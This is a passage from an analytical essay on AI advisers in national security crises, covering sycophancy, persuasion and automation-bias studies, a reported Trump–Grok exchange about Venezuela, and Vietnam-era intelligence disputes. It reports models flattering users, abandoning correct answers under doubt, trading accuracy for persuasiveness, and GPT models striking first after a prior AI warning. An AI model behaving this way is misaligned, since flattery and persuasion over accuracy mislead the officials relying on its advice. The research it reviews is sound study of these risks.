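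A leader who questions one model about its own assessment is in roughly the position of the judge with a single expert. She would probably do better to have the model defend opposite answers in two separate conversations, quoting the documents it relies on. But in the experiments the answer was in the text, so an honest debater could find a passage that supported it. In a crisis, there may be no document that settles why a rival moved its launchers.

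*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park, Karger and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to her problem. Its 991 participants answered six questions about future events and could consult an AI assistant. Those with a strong assistant were about a quarter more accurate than a control group, whose weaker assistant gave no forecasts. The researchers told one strong assistant to follow good forecasting practice and another to be overconfident and neglect base rates (how often such events usually happen). Both improved people's accuracy. This is encouraging, but the study doesn't establish whether the conversation helped or people simply benefited from a well-informed model's estimate.

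### A model that agrees with the questioner

These benefits depend on getting an answer that doesn't just repeat what the questioner already thinks. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), by Cheng, Lee, Khadpe and colleagues, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did, even when the users described deceiving or manipulating someone.

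The researchers then ran two preregistered experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a model. Those who talked to a sycophantic version became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. This gives developers a commercial reason to keep some of the flattery, and it makes user satisfaction a poor guide to the quality of the advice.

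Asking a model to check its answer can make the answer worse. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) describes tests in which users said they doubted a model's answer and asked whether it was sure. The models often abandoned correct answers, and one, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted a mistake on nearly every question. Newer models probably give way less often. Still, if a model gives way under mild pressure, its second answer mainly reflects how doubtful the leader sounded.

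An agreeable model can also mislead a user without saying anything false. Batista and Griffiths of Princeton showed how in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026). Their 557 participants tried to discover a hidden rule about sets of three numbers, with an AI system supplying examples. If the rule is "any even numbers" but a participant suspects "numbers that rise by two", examples like 2, 4, 6 and 10, 12, 14 fit the rule and also seem to support his guess. If the system keeps offering such examples, he grows more confident but gets no closer to the truth. Ordinary models hindered discovery and inflated confidence about as much as models instructed to be sycophantic. Participants who saw examples drawn without regard to their guess found the rule five times as often.

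Quarrels and number puzzles differ greatly from intelligence work, and officials may be more guarded than the participants were. But in Friedman's survey, officials were sensitive to wording even with no AI involved. If an official words a question to fit her suspicion and the model's answer then leans toward that wording, both biases favor her suspicion.

The inflated body counts were a human version of this problem. Inflating them required many people to learn what their superiors wanted, but a single sentence in a request hinting at the preferred answer can skew a model's assessment. Staff can at least remove that sentence and ask again.

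### The launchers, asked about in two ways

In a constructed example with invented figures, the staff knows that the rival's launchers left their garrisons at night, that vehicles carrying spare missiles followed, and that the rival issued no public warning to aircraft and ships. One officer asks a language model to "confirm they are preparing to strike". Another asks, "What would we see if this were an exercise?"

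The first officer gets a list of the three observations, each with a sentence on why a state preparing to strike would act that way. Everything on the list is true, but it leaves out how often a state would do the same things for other reasons, so the officer can't tell whether the observations make a strike more likely. It also leaves out any signs that should have appeared before a strike but didn't.

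The second officer gets a more useful answer, which lists signs of an exercise to look for: a public warning to aircraft and ships, foreign observers, a similar movement in the same month last year. The staff checks and finds none of them. The answer doesn't mention that a rival could stage an exercise as cover, as Egypt did before attacking Israel in October 1973. More importantly, both questions leave out a third explanation, that the rival fears an attack and is hiding its launchers.

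The table shows how likely each observation would be under each explanation. The results come from the rule HES-70 used to combine an adviser's answers, with the observations treated as independent.

| | Preparing to strike | Exercise | Hiding from a feared attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| Launchers leave at night | 90% | 60% | 90% |
| Spare missiles follow | 80% | 70% | 50% |
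| No public warning | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Result | 31% | 12% | 57% |

When the staff considers all three explanations, the most likely is that the rival is afraid, and the chance of a strike is 31 percent. If the staff considers only a strike and an exercise, the chance of a strike rises to 72 percent, because the absence of a public warning is strong evidence against an exercise and a strike is the only other explanation. So the second officer could end up as alarmed as the first, despite asking the more open-minded question and receiving an honest answer.

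It would be better to ask the adviser for every plausible explanation, including fear of an attack, and for what the staff should have seen under each but hasn't. Suppose someone then checks whether warheads have left their storage site and sees no movement. If the chance of seeing no movement is 20 percent before a strike, 95 percent during an exercise and 60 percent when the rival is hiding its launchers, the probability of a strike falls from 31 to 12 percent. It should fall only if the satellites could have detected the warheads leaving.

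A capable model might well mention the third explanation unprompted, but the leader shouldn't count on that. If the model omits it, she can't notice unless she or someone near her has already thought of it. A regional specialist, who might know that the rival hid its launchers the last time it expected an attack, would help most here.

### Persuasion and accuracy

Asking for the best case against an assessment carries its own risk, because it asks for a persuasive argument, and the largest study of AI persuasion suggests that such arguments can be less accurate. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin, Hewitt and colleagues had 19 language models discuss 707 British political issues with nearly 77,000 people and measured how far the participants' opinions moved.

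Two of the models were 41 and 52 percent more persuasive in conversation than in a fixed message of about 200 words. An adviser that answers questions may therefore change a leader's mind more than a written report from the same adviser would, whether the adviser or the leader is right.

The researchers also studied what made models more persuasive. Extra training for persuasion raised persuasiveness by up to 51 percent, and instructions on how to argue raised it by up to 27 percent. Tailoring the argument to the individual mattered much less. The most persuasive instruction was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence. But the researchers checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims and found that the methods that increased persuasion tended to reduce accuracy. When one version of GPT-4o was told to provide information, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78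 percent under other instructions.

A careful leader asks for facts to back up an argument, but her request resembles the instruction that made GPT-4o less accurate. If the adviser responds with twenty specific, checkable claims about the rival's past exercises, she may check two, find them correct and trust the rest.

The participants were British adults discussing politics with models instructed to change their minds. A crisis adviser would normally have different instructions, and a cabinet minister may be harder to persuade, or may only believe that she is. The decline in accuracy also isn't inevitable. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had a model argue with 2,190 people about conspiracy theories they believed. Belief fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect was still present two months later. A professional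 fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 99.2 percent of them true. But the model was usually arguing for the side the evidence supported, and an adviser arguing for a weak explanation of a troop movement has fewer true facts to use.

By 2026, expertise seemed to offer people little protection against being outargued by AI. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, a June preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, reported that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Success at raising money isn't evidence of good judgement about a foreign government, so a regional specialist who disagrees with the model in a meeting could have the better case and still lose the argument.

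Calabria (2026), in *Folly, Persuasion, and Deceit*, expects this problem to grow as models improve, because a system that makes fewer routine errors may also be able to mislead more convincingly. He mainly fears that AI will make leaders overconfident in a nuclear crisis, for instance by persuading them that an enemy's forces are more vulnerable to a first strike than they are. This is a forecast, and a system with fewer errors would also deserve more trust. But the danger he describes is plausible, since a leader whose model is nearly always right gets little practice at noticing when it is wrong.

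### Explanations that support wrong answers

The most common follow-up question is probably "Why?" In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan, Liao and colleagues (2025) studied how people use the reply. They first watched people think aloud while using a language model to answer factual questions. Then, in a preregistered experiment with 308 participants, they varied whether the model's answers included an explanation, whether they cited sources, and whether the explanation contradicted itself.

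Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. A leader who asks why the movement is defensive will therefore tend to trust the judgement more after hearing the reasons, even if it is mistaken. The experiments with hidden hints also showed that the stated reasons may not be what produced the judgement.

Participants relied less on wrong answers when the model provided sources, and also when its explanation was inconsistent. A staff can therefore ask which intercept or photograph supports each claim, and then open it. It can also compare the explanations from repeated runs, since the model may rely on the rival's doctrine in one and treat it as irrelevant in another.

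The experiment used questions with known answers, so participants with sources could often check whether an answer was correct. Sources on a government's intentions are harder to use. A link to a real speech by the rival's defence minister confirms that he made the speech, but the reader still has to decide whether he meant it.

### President Trump's questions to Grok

The best-known report of a leader questioning a chatbot about a military operation is in *What Trump Has Built* (Cortellessa, 2026), a TIME profile of President Trump. *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026) quotes the passage. Elon Musk came to the Oval Office in December 2025 for a meeting that the profile calls clandestine, and Trump spent hours asking Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, about his presidency and legacy. At the time, Trump was ordering missile strikes on Venezuelan boats that he alleged were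 smuggling drugs.

Trump asked Grok how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. According to an official who was there, the chatbot answered that Maduro was repressive and deeply unpopular and that many Venezuelans would probably celebrate his downfall. American forces seized Maduro on 3 January 2026, and people celebrated in the streets. Officials told TIME that Trump came away thinking Grok was ingenious.

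The account of the exchange depends on one unnamed official, and no transcript has been published. It isn't known exactly how the question was worded, whether Trump asked any follow-up questions about what could go wrong, or whether the answer affected his decision. The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026) notes that no evidence has emerged that the chatbot determined the operation. Trump was already attacking Venezuelan boats, and he may have been looking for reassurance or just trying out the chatbot in front of its owner.

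If the official's account is accurate, Grok correctly answered a fairly easy question. PolitiFact cites a March poll in which 72 percent of Venezuelans approved of the opposition leader María Corina Machado. Supporting her isn't the same as supporting an American raid, but anyone who followed the country knew that Maduro had many enemies. The prediction was also hard to get wrong, because in a country of nearly 30 million people, "many" could celebrate even if most stayed at home in fear.

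The question left out what would happen next. Maduro's former vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over, according to RTVI's *Трамп перед захватом Мадуро встретился с Маском и советовался с Grok*, a Russian-language summary of the profile. In July, PBS (2026) reported Trump's view that Venezuela was "not ready yet" for elections. A regional specialist would probably have wanted to discuss who would govern the country, and one may have done so in another meeting. Asking how people will react to a capture is a bit like asking for a body count, because an encouraging answer to either doesn't settle whether the policy will work.

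Trump's reported conclusion gives the chatbot authority it has not earned. One correct answer about a public mood that a poll had already measured is poor evidence that a chatbot can judge the consequences of war. According to RTVI's summary, Cortellessa makes a broader point: the success in Venezuela convinced Trump that boldness succeeds where caution has failed, and the later attack on Iran showed how quickly such confidence can become hubris. That point is about confidence in the use of force, and nothing public connects Grok to the decision on Iran.

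We can't tell from the report whether Grok was being sycophantic, because its answer suited the president's policy but also agreed with the polling. A contrary answer would not have proved that a chatbot was well informed, either. On the morning of the raid, WIRED asked several chatbots why the United States had captured Maduro. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* recounts that ChatGPT's free version wrongly contradicted the question, replying, "That didn't happen."

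MeriTalk's *House Democrats Demand White House Preserve AI Chatbot Records* describes a letter of 28 October 2026 in which two senior House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, asked Trump whether he had been seeking Grok's advice on official business. They called the technology "highly manipulable and demonstrably error-prone" and requested a closed-door briefing by 11 November. Both are political opponents of Trump, and their letter consists mostly of questions. It also cites the mistaken report about a Chinese ship and allegations that excessive reliance on AI contributed to an American strike on an Iranian school, which killed more than 100 children. The Korea Times points out that neither case establishes a role for Grok.

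Their request for records is useful whatever the answers are. Raskin and Garcia argue that the law on presidential records covers what the president and his staff typed and what the chatbots replied. A White House official told Politico that the administration keeps every record the law requires. According to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*, the National Archives already expects agencies to keep records of their AI use and its results when they rely on them to make decisions. The questions matter as much as the replies, because an official who read only the reply in the launcher example would see a strong case for a strike without knowing that somebody had asked the model to confirm one.

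### When to trust an assessment less after questioning it

Questioning is most likely to lower undue trust when the answer sends someone to look at evidence outside the conversation. If a leader asks "What should we have seen by now if they were about to strike?", satellite analysts can look for those signs and report findings that the model didn't write. "Why do you think so?" and "Are you sure?" only produce more text from the model. After ten such questions, a leader may feel that she has cross-examined her adviser thoroughly, but all the answers come from one model drawing on one set of documents, so they shouldn't count as separate opinions.

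It also helps if the questions don't reveal what the leader hopes to hear. Someone who hasn't heard her view could write them. Her staff could also ask for the probability of a strike in one fresh conversation and the probability of no strike in another. If the two answers add up to 130 percent, the model's answers are leaning toward whatever the question proposes, and she should give both figures less weight. She could make the test stricter by writing down beforehand which answer would change her decision. If no answer would, she has already decided and is only collecting arguments.

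People who ask in this way can expose unearned authority more easily with an adviser that answers questions than with the Vietnam indicators. For people who ask casually or want support, such an adviser probably makes the problem worse than a bare number would. A general who wanted good news from HES had to accept the percentage he was given or pressure the people who produced it. A general using a language model can keep rewording the question, and each answer he likes will come with reasons.

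The effect on dissent depends on what the leader does with the model's account of the rival's fears. If she asks a regional specialist what is wrong with it, the specialist gets a hearing that might not otherwise have happened. But she may never consult the specialist if she feels that she has now heard the other side. She could then miss the kind of objection Thompson raised during the Cuban crisis. When Kennedy doubted that negotiation would get the missiles out of Cuba, Thompson told him that he disagreed, though Kennedy hadn't asked for the case against his own view. A staff can instruct a model to volunteer objections, but only if someone wants them enough to write the instruction and keep it in place when the objections become annoying.

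## Speed and the time left for checking

A leader needs time to question an AI assessment, read the intercepts it cites and call a specialist. A language model can write the assessment within minutes, so she might have more time for these checks than if human analysts had written it. But she might instead act sooner, without checking. Officials in Vietnam seldom faced this choice because few decisions had to wait for a hamlet's grade.

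### Months, days and minutes

Advisers graded their hamlets monthly, so over five years officials would have received about 60 grades for each one. A single bad grade usually did little harm, but errors could build up, as they did when bombing lowered the scores that guided later bombing. Critics also had time to build a case. Researchers interviewed villagers in the summer of 1967, Tunney's inquiry heard from advisers in 1969, and the revised system replaced the original in 1970. But having time for a check doesn't mean that anyone will act on the result. The government took more than two years to fix a fault its own study had found in the first year.

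A nuclear crisis may last only days. President Kennedy learned of the Soviet missiles in Cuba on 16 October 1962, and Khrushchev announced their withdrawal on 28 October. Kennedy and his advisers spent most of the first week arguing in secret, and some who had first favoured an air strike came to support a naval blockade. A monthly report would have been useless to them, but they had time to hear Thompson's view of Khrushchev and to change their minds.

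Leaders have only minutes to decide what to do about a reported missile attack. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and a missile fired from a nearby submarine takes much less. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that a president would have six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar screen.

AI would probably do different work in these two situations. In the launcher crisis, people have hours or days to consider a written assessment. After a missile warning, they have little time to read four paragraphs, so AI would more likely be sorting the signals from satellites and radars.

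*What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025) describes the best-known false alarm of this kind. In September 1983, a Soviet early warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a real attack was unlikely to involve only five, and he knew the system was new and relatively untested. He judged the alarm false and did not report an attack. The system had mistaken sunlight on clouds for missiles. Petrov later received an official reprimand for not following protocol.

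Petrov's objection was qualitative dissent, and he could make it within minutes because it relied on what he already knew. In a crisis that lasts days, someone who doubts an assessment can look for more evidence, but after a missile warning he has only his existing knowledge and data from other sensors.

### Following a wrong warning

Automation bias can lead people to overlook a danger because the machine gave no alert, or to act on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. Experiments usually test the second error, since it is easier to set up.

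The experiment closest to Petrov's situation comes from an undergraduate thesis. In the experiment, 113 participants worked through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each, they had a minute and 45 seconds to read 25 warning indicators, estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. Some also saw a risk assessment based on the same indicators and supposedly written by a language model. After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. In the fifth, the indicators didn't look alarming, but the AI assessment put the chance of a launch at 67 percent and recommended a strike.

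| Group | Share who struck first in the fifth crisis |
|---|---|
| No AI advice | 8.8% |
| AI that had seemed reliable so far | 31.4% |
| AI that had already raised one obvious false alarm | 9.1% |

The AI had no information that the participants lacked, so its warning shouldn't have counted for much against indicators they could read themselves. Going by the percentages, only 11 of 35 people struck first with the reliable-seeming AI, against 3 of 34 without AI, which is little evidence for a conclusion about nuclear war. About two thirds of the participants had no relevant expertise. No group received the same advice from a human, and people might have deferred just as much to a trusted analyst.

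Everyone also had the same time limit, so the thesis can't show whether time pressure caused the deference. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) tested that directly. Participants solved logic puzzles about which medicine to give a sick alien, with advice from an AI that recommended the best medicine about 60 percent of the time. In the larger of two experiments, with 316 people, some participants worked against timers. When the advice appeared together with the puzzle, people without timers copied 41 percent of the AI's wrong or second-best answers. People with timers copied 59 percent and spent 41 seconds on each puzzle instead of 76.

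Even so, hurried participants scored 0.74 out of 1 for accuracy with the AI's advice, compared with 0.51 for those working alone. A rushed staff could therefore defer too much to a flawed AI and still do better than it would without one.

Hurried people who had to answer before seeing the AI's advice copied fewer of its mistakes (44 percent). Swaroop and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people who had less time to reconsider a first answer usually relied less on the AI. Perhaps people in a hurry tend to keep whichever answer they have first. If so, time pressure makes an officer more likely to follow the AI's assessment if she sees it first, and more likely to keep her own judgement, good or bad, if she has already written it down.

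A newer experiment with experts found a smaller effect. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with AI. The AI improved their accuracy overall, but in about 7 percent of the assisted estimates, the experts gave up a correct judgement because of its bad advice. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more common, but it made the experts rely more on the AI, and their errors were larger when they wrongly followed it. More experienced participants relied on it less.

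### Experience and training

People who know a little about AI may be more likely to over-rely on it than people who know nothing. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with seven or ten seconds for each. Participants then received advice, sometimes wrong, that they were told came from an AI or a human analyst. After AI advice, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer about 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with a moderate background in AI and 16 percent for those with the most. A change wasn't always a mistake, since the advice was often right. The survey also dates from 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

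Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the test in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to identify the aircraft, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of all trials and the public in 9.0 percent. In trials where the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 and 18.2 percent. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been thoroughly tested, but this made almost no difference to the public.

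West Point teaches its cadets about AI and decision-making, which may explain the result, but Kahn and colleagues accept that they can't prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, correctly identifying 77 percent of practice aircraft, compared with 52 percent for the public. The difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for skill at the task.

The paper reports that cadets and civilians alike rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials. The advice was correct in only about half the trials, so this would mean that people rejected nearly nine-tenths of the correct advice. The figure probably includes many trials in which people had already given the right answer and kept it, so it does not by itself show widespread distrust.

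Distrusting a correct system can also be deadly. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own wrong judgement instead. Training that only shows officers how machines fail could make this kind of mistake more likely. In the thesis, one obvious false alarm was enough to stop people from following a bad warning, but officers also need practice at recognising when a warning is correct.

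### Reasons to expect more time

All these experiments gave people seconds or minutes. The Carnegie Endowment's 2024 workshop is more relevant to a crisis that lasts days. *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) describes how a group of technology and regional experts discussed an invented Chinese blockade of Taiwan. The group was offered a hypothetical AI assistant that could suggest military actions and explain the likely consequences. The experts asked how the system worked and wanted to weigh its advice against that of the human experts at the table.

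Chivvis and Kavanagh concluded that AI could slow decisions down. Officials would need time to examine the assistant and to evaluate and authenticate the extra material that AI systems produce. They might also have to deal with faked evidence, such as a video of Taiwan's president being arrested by Chinese forces, and doubts about whether a person or a machine had chosen China's latest move. The delay could give officials time to reconsider their assumptions, but they could also lose the initiative.

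The workshop is weak evidence about how long any of this would take. Chivvis and Kavanagh don't give the number of participants or describe a comparison group that worked without AI. The assistant was imaginary, so nobody could measure how long checking it would take. The experts were also new to it. Officials who have used a system every day for a year may no longer ask how it works, especially if it has usually been right. Chivvis and Kavanagh think prior experience and training could decide whether AI helps.

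AI could recognise a missile attack, or a false alarm, sooner, which Messmer suggests would give leaders more time to decide and to de-escalate. If a warning staff needed five minutes to interpret a signal and AI cut this to one, Reagan's six minutes to decide would become ten. Ground radar should pick up missiles some minutes after a satellite detects their launch, so the extra time might be enough to expose a false alarm. But Messmer also warns that AI could raise false alarms of its own, and that operators might have neither the time nor the information to challenge them.

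One good check can make a large difference. In the earlier example of a model that looked for preparations for an attack, only 15 percent of the warnings were correct. Suppose the staff then consults a second sensor that is equally accurate and makes its mistakes independently. The chance that the preparations are real rises to 77 percent if the second sensor also gives a warning, and falls to 2 percent if it doesn't. In the launcher crisis, a check this informative could justify waiting several hours for another satellite to pass. After a missile warning, the staff wouldn't have hours to wait and would have to rely on sensors that were already working.

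Consulting a second language model may be quicker than checking a second sensor, but the second model can repeat the first one's mistake. The thesis also ran its experiment on two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, ten times under each condition. In the fifth crisis, neither model struck first in any run when it had only the indicators. When it also had the warning from the AI that seemed reliable, GPT-3.5 struck first in nine of ten runs and GPT-4 in four. Newer models may resist such a warning better, but it is safer to give the second model the evidence without the first model's conclusion.

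### Where the saved time goes

After a missile warning, the missile's flight time sets the deadline, so faster analysis gives the leader more time, which she can use to wait for confirmation. In the launcher crisis there may be no fixed deadline, and the meeting takes place when the staff has something to present. If a language model writes an assessment in ten minutes that would have taken analysts six hours, the staff could use the time saved to call specialists and examine the imagery, or it could hold the meeting nearly six hours earlier. A leader who believes her rival is using AI to decide faster will be tempted to hold the meeting earlier.

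Incentives in military organisations often favour earlier action. During the 2026 war with Iran, American commanders reportedly used the Maven Smart System, which combines sensor data to help identify targets, to get information in minutes that had once taken hours or days. Kahn and colleagues consider such tools a key part of how the United States attacked thousands of targets in a short time. At least some of the time saved seems to have gone into more strikes, though this doesn't show that officers skipped their checks. Finding targets is also a different job from judging a government's intentions.

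Habits formed in fast work might carry over into a slower crisis. In the smaller experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, people alternated between puzzles with and without a timer, and the timer had no significant effect on how often they copied the AI's mistakes. This seems to be partly because people who had worked with the timer kept hurrying after it was removed. Officers who have spent months approving targets within minutes could also rush an assessment they have two days to consider.

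The volume of AI output can also use up the time saved. Suppose a staff can check 12 assessments a day. It can check them all if its analysts write 12, but only a fifth if a language model writes 60. Officials had a similar problem with the mass of HES printouts, though they had months to choose which ones to examine. Requesting fewer assessments from the model would help more than asking the staff to read faster.

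Spending more time with an assessment doesn't necessarily mean scrutinizing it more. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that people took much longer to respond when a model's explanation was extremely persuasive, but their decisions were no more accurate overall. A staff could protect some time for checking by holding the meeting when it would have without AI. Before reading the assessment, each adviser could write down a view and name one piece of evidence to verify. Officers caught the false report about the Chinese ship only when aircraft were already in the air, and a check like this might have caught it before anyone planned a boarding.

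The comparison with Vietnam is weaker in a crisis that lasts days, but it still holds. An AI assessment can't mislead a government for years in such a crisis, as HES percentages could, but one mistake could do more damage than a long run of inaccurate HES grades. A leader can still trust an answer more than its record justifies and not call a specialist. The specialist has hours instead of years to make her case, so it matters more that somebody calls her early.

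The comparison is much weaker for a missile warning, because nobody can gather local knowledge in six minutes. False alarms like Petrov's are a better precedent than body counts. But officers form their opinion of a warning system before those six minutes, over years of drills, tests and quiet nights on duty. During those years, critics have as much time as they had in Vietnam to find out what the system gets wrong. Petrov could doubt his screen partly because he already knew how little the system had been tested.

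## How dissent survives or disappears inside a government

Consulting the regional specialist early helps only if her objection isn't dropped at the meeting. Some of the Vietnam War's best-informed critics were government analysts with their own numbers, although the stories about Lansdale and FitzGerald suggest that dissenters lost because they had judgement and the other side had numbers.

### The dispute over enemy strength

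Sam Adams was a young CIA analyst who studied the Viet Cong, for a time almost alone, from captured documents. In August 1966 he read one that put the number of guerrillas and militia in the coastal province of Binh Dinh at about 50,000. The American command's official list had fewer than 5,000 there. He found gaps elsewhere and came to think that the enemy had nearly 600,000 people in South Vietnam, while the command's total in 1967 was just under 300,000.

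Much of the disagreement was about whom to count. The Viet Cong's self-defence militia served part-time, were often poorly armed, and stayed near their own villages. The command argued that including them would exaggerate the threat. Adams replied that the militia planted mines and booby traps, and that American units included them in the body count when they died.

His point about the body count concerns bookkeeping. Suppose, with invented figures, that a command lists 250,000 enemy soldiers, counts 50,000 dead in a year and estimates 40,000 recruits. By that count, the enemy has shrunk by 10,000. But if 20,000 of the dead were militia who had never been on the list, the listed force lost only 30,000 and, with its recruits, grew by 10,000.

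The command also worried about press coverage. In August 1967 General Abrams, then Westmoreland's deputy, cabled Washington that an enemy strength total above 420,000 would lead the press to "an erroneous and gloomy conclusion". A year later Abrams worried about people leaning toward the better HES grades. The command's negotiators insisted on a total below 300,000, and in September the CIA conceded. The national intelligence estimate of November 1967 put the enemy's military strength at 223,000 to 248,000. It listed 75,000 to 85,000 political workers separately and discussed the self-defence militia in the text but left it out of the total.

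Both sides had numbers. Prose can hide an inconvenient fact as well as a statistic can, and the command got a smaller number partly by moving people from a table to a paragraph, where anyone who read only the total would have missed them.

Eleven weeks later, the Tet Offensive struck more than a hundred towns and cities. The CIA reopened the argument with much higher totals, and the two sides never agreed. Village militia did little of the fighting and the surprise had other causes, so Tet doesn't prove that Adams was right. He left the agency in 1973 and published his accusations in *Harper's* in 1975. When CBS broadcast a documentary based on them in 1982, Westmoreland sued for libel, but he dropped the case in 1985 before the jury decided it.

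### The systems analysts and attrition

The Pentagon's Systems Analysis office, run by Alain Enthoven, was the office most closely identified with McNamara's faith in numbers, but it also produced some of the best arguments against attrition. Thomas Thayer, who led its work on Southeast Asia, edited a monthly report that tested official claims about the war against the military's own data.

In the spring of 1967 Westmoreland wanted up to 200,000 more troops. Enthoven sent McNamara a memo, later published in the Pentagon Papers, that used records of firefights to argue against the request. The enemy had started the shooting in more than 90 percent of company-sized fights, so it could hold its losses to about 2,000 a week by fighting less often, however many Americans were there. On the most optimistic assumptions, 200,000 more Americans would raise those losses to 3,700 a week, about 400 more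 than the enemy could bear. Enthoven wrote that, in theory, this would finish the enemy in ten years.

His ten-year estimate depended on the size of the enemy force, which was the question Adams had raised. A net loss of 400 a week is 20,800 a year, or 208,000 over a decade, so an enemy twice that size would last twenty years even if it recruited no faster. A critic who combined the two analyses could have made a strong case against attrition on the strategy's own terms, without arguing about the will of the Viet Cong.

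Johnson approved far fewer troops than Westmoreland wanted, but McNamara already had his own doubts, and the memo may not have changed his mind. In *How Much Is Enough?* (1971), Enthoven and his colleague K. Wayne Smith wrote that the office had little influence on how the military fought the war. The Joint Chiefs of Staff disliked Thayer's report and tried to restrict its circulation. The CIA had a similar experience when it repeatedly found that bombing North Vietnam wasn't stopping the flow of men and supplies.

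### Is a rival organisation enough?

These cases suggest that dissent needs a rival organisation with its own evidence. Adams worked outside the military's chain of command and had documents that contradicted its list. Enthoven reported to the secretary of defense. Tunney's district adviser knew his hamlets, but he could report only to his superiors.

The CIA had its own evidence but still signed the estimate. Its director, Richard Helms, wanted agreed figures without an open fight with the military. The systems analysts' arguments carried more weight after Tet, when the generals asked for about 206,000 more men and a new secretary of defense, Clark Clifford, was asking what the troops would achieve. A rival organisation preserved the evidence until officials wanted it, but had no way to make them want it sooner.

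AI could help dissenting analysts gather evidence much faster. Adams spent months working through captured papers. With a language model, an analyst in his position could search thousands of translated documents in a day, list every mention of militia and check the promising ones by hand. A small office could challenge a large one, as long as it had access to the documents and a director who would defend the result. This advantage over 1967 would be smaller if both offices used the same model.

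### Agencies that share a model

In a 2026 essay for Time, *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?*, the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo warns of what she calls synthetic consensus, in which several assessments could agree because they came from the same AI models. According to the summary in Head Topics' *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship*, she expects the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the State Department and the military services to rely on the same underlying models, built from overlapping data.

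If the CIA and the military command had both used the same model to estimate enemy strength in 1967, they might have reached the same number without an argument. Hundreds of official reports repeated the command's total, and only a few captured documents contradicted it. A model that gave weight to repetition would have favoured the command's total, and each organisation could have cited the other's estimate as confirmation.

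Agencies could mistake repetition for confirmation long before AI. Before the 2003 war, American claims that Iraq had mobile weapons laboratories relied heavily on the fabricated account of one defector, code-named Curveball. Investigators were eventually able to trace the claims to him. When several agencies use the same model, a tendency in how it weighs evidence is harder to trace, because each agency may have read different reports.

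Yarhi-Milo's prediction about what agencies will buy may be wrong. CNN's sources described a variety of tools across the government, but if most are copies of commercial products, tools with different names may run on the same model. Anyone who asks how an AI assistant works, as the experts in the Carnegie workshop did, should also ask which other agencies use it.

Her other warning is that a single probability can hide a disagreement. Her example, as described by Head Topics, is the search for Osama bin Laden in 2011. President Obama's advisers had seen largely the same intelligence but gave different estimates of how likely it was that bin Laden was in the compound in Abbottabad. She imagines an AI system that combines their views into a probability of 63.7 percent. The figure looks precise, but it leaves out which evidence each adviser believed and how each weighed the risk of acting against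 the risk of waiting.

The arithmetic supports her. Suppose three advisers say 95, 60 and 40 percent, roughly the range in published accounts of the search. The average is 65 percent, which is a reasonable summary if all three have read the same file. But if each started at 50 percent and has separate evidence, the rule that HES-70 used to combine answers gives 95 percent, because the 60 and the 40 cancel out. Choosing between 65 and 95 requires judging how much the advisers' evidence overlaps, and a president who sees only the result doesn't know that anyone made that judgement.

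A single figure also hides who disagrees. In the 2002 intelligence estimate on Iraq, most agencies thought certain aluminium tubes were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. The Energy Department, which had the government's leading centrifuge experts, thought they probably weren't. The estimate recorded the department's dissent, so a careful reader could find it. If a system had averaged the agencies' judgments, the most relevant opinion would have shifted the result by only a few percentage points.

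Dissent can disappear inside a government without AI. People supplied all the probabilities that Obama received from his advisers, and he later complained that these disguised uncertainty instead of giving him more useful information. A language model could set out the disagreement in full if asked, but Yarhi-Milo fears that officials will ask for a single probability instead.

### What agreement is worth

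The danger of synthetic consensus depends on how much a leader should learn when her sources agree. Take three sources that each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80 percent of the time. If they judge independently, all three are right in 51.2 percent of cases and all three are wrong in 0.8 percent. When they agree, the chance that they are right is

$$\frac{0.8^3}{0.8^3 + 0.2^3} = \frac{0.512}{0.520} \approx 98.5\%$$

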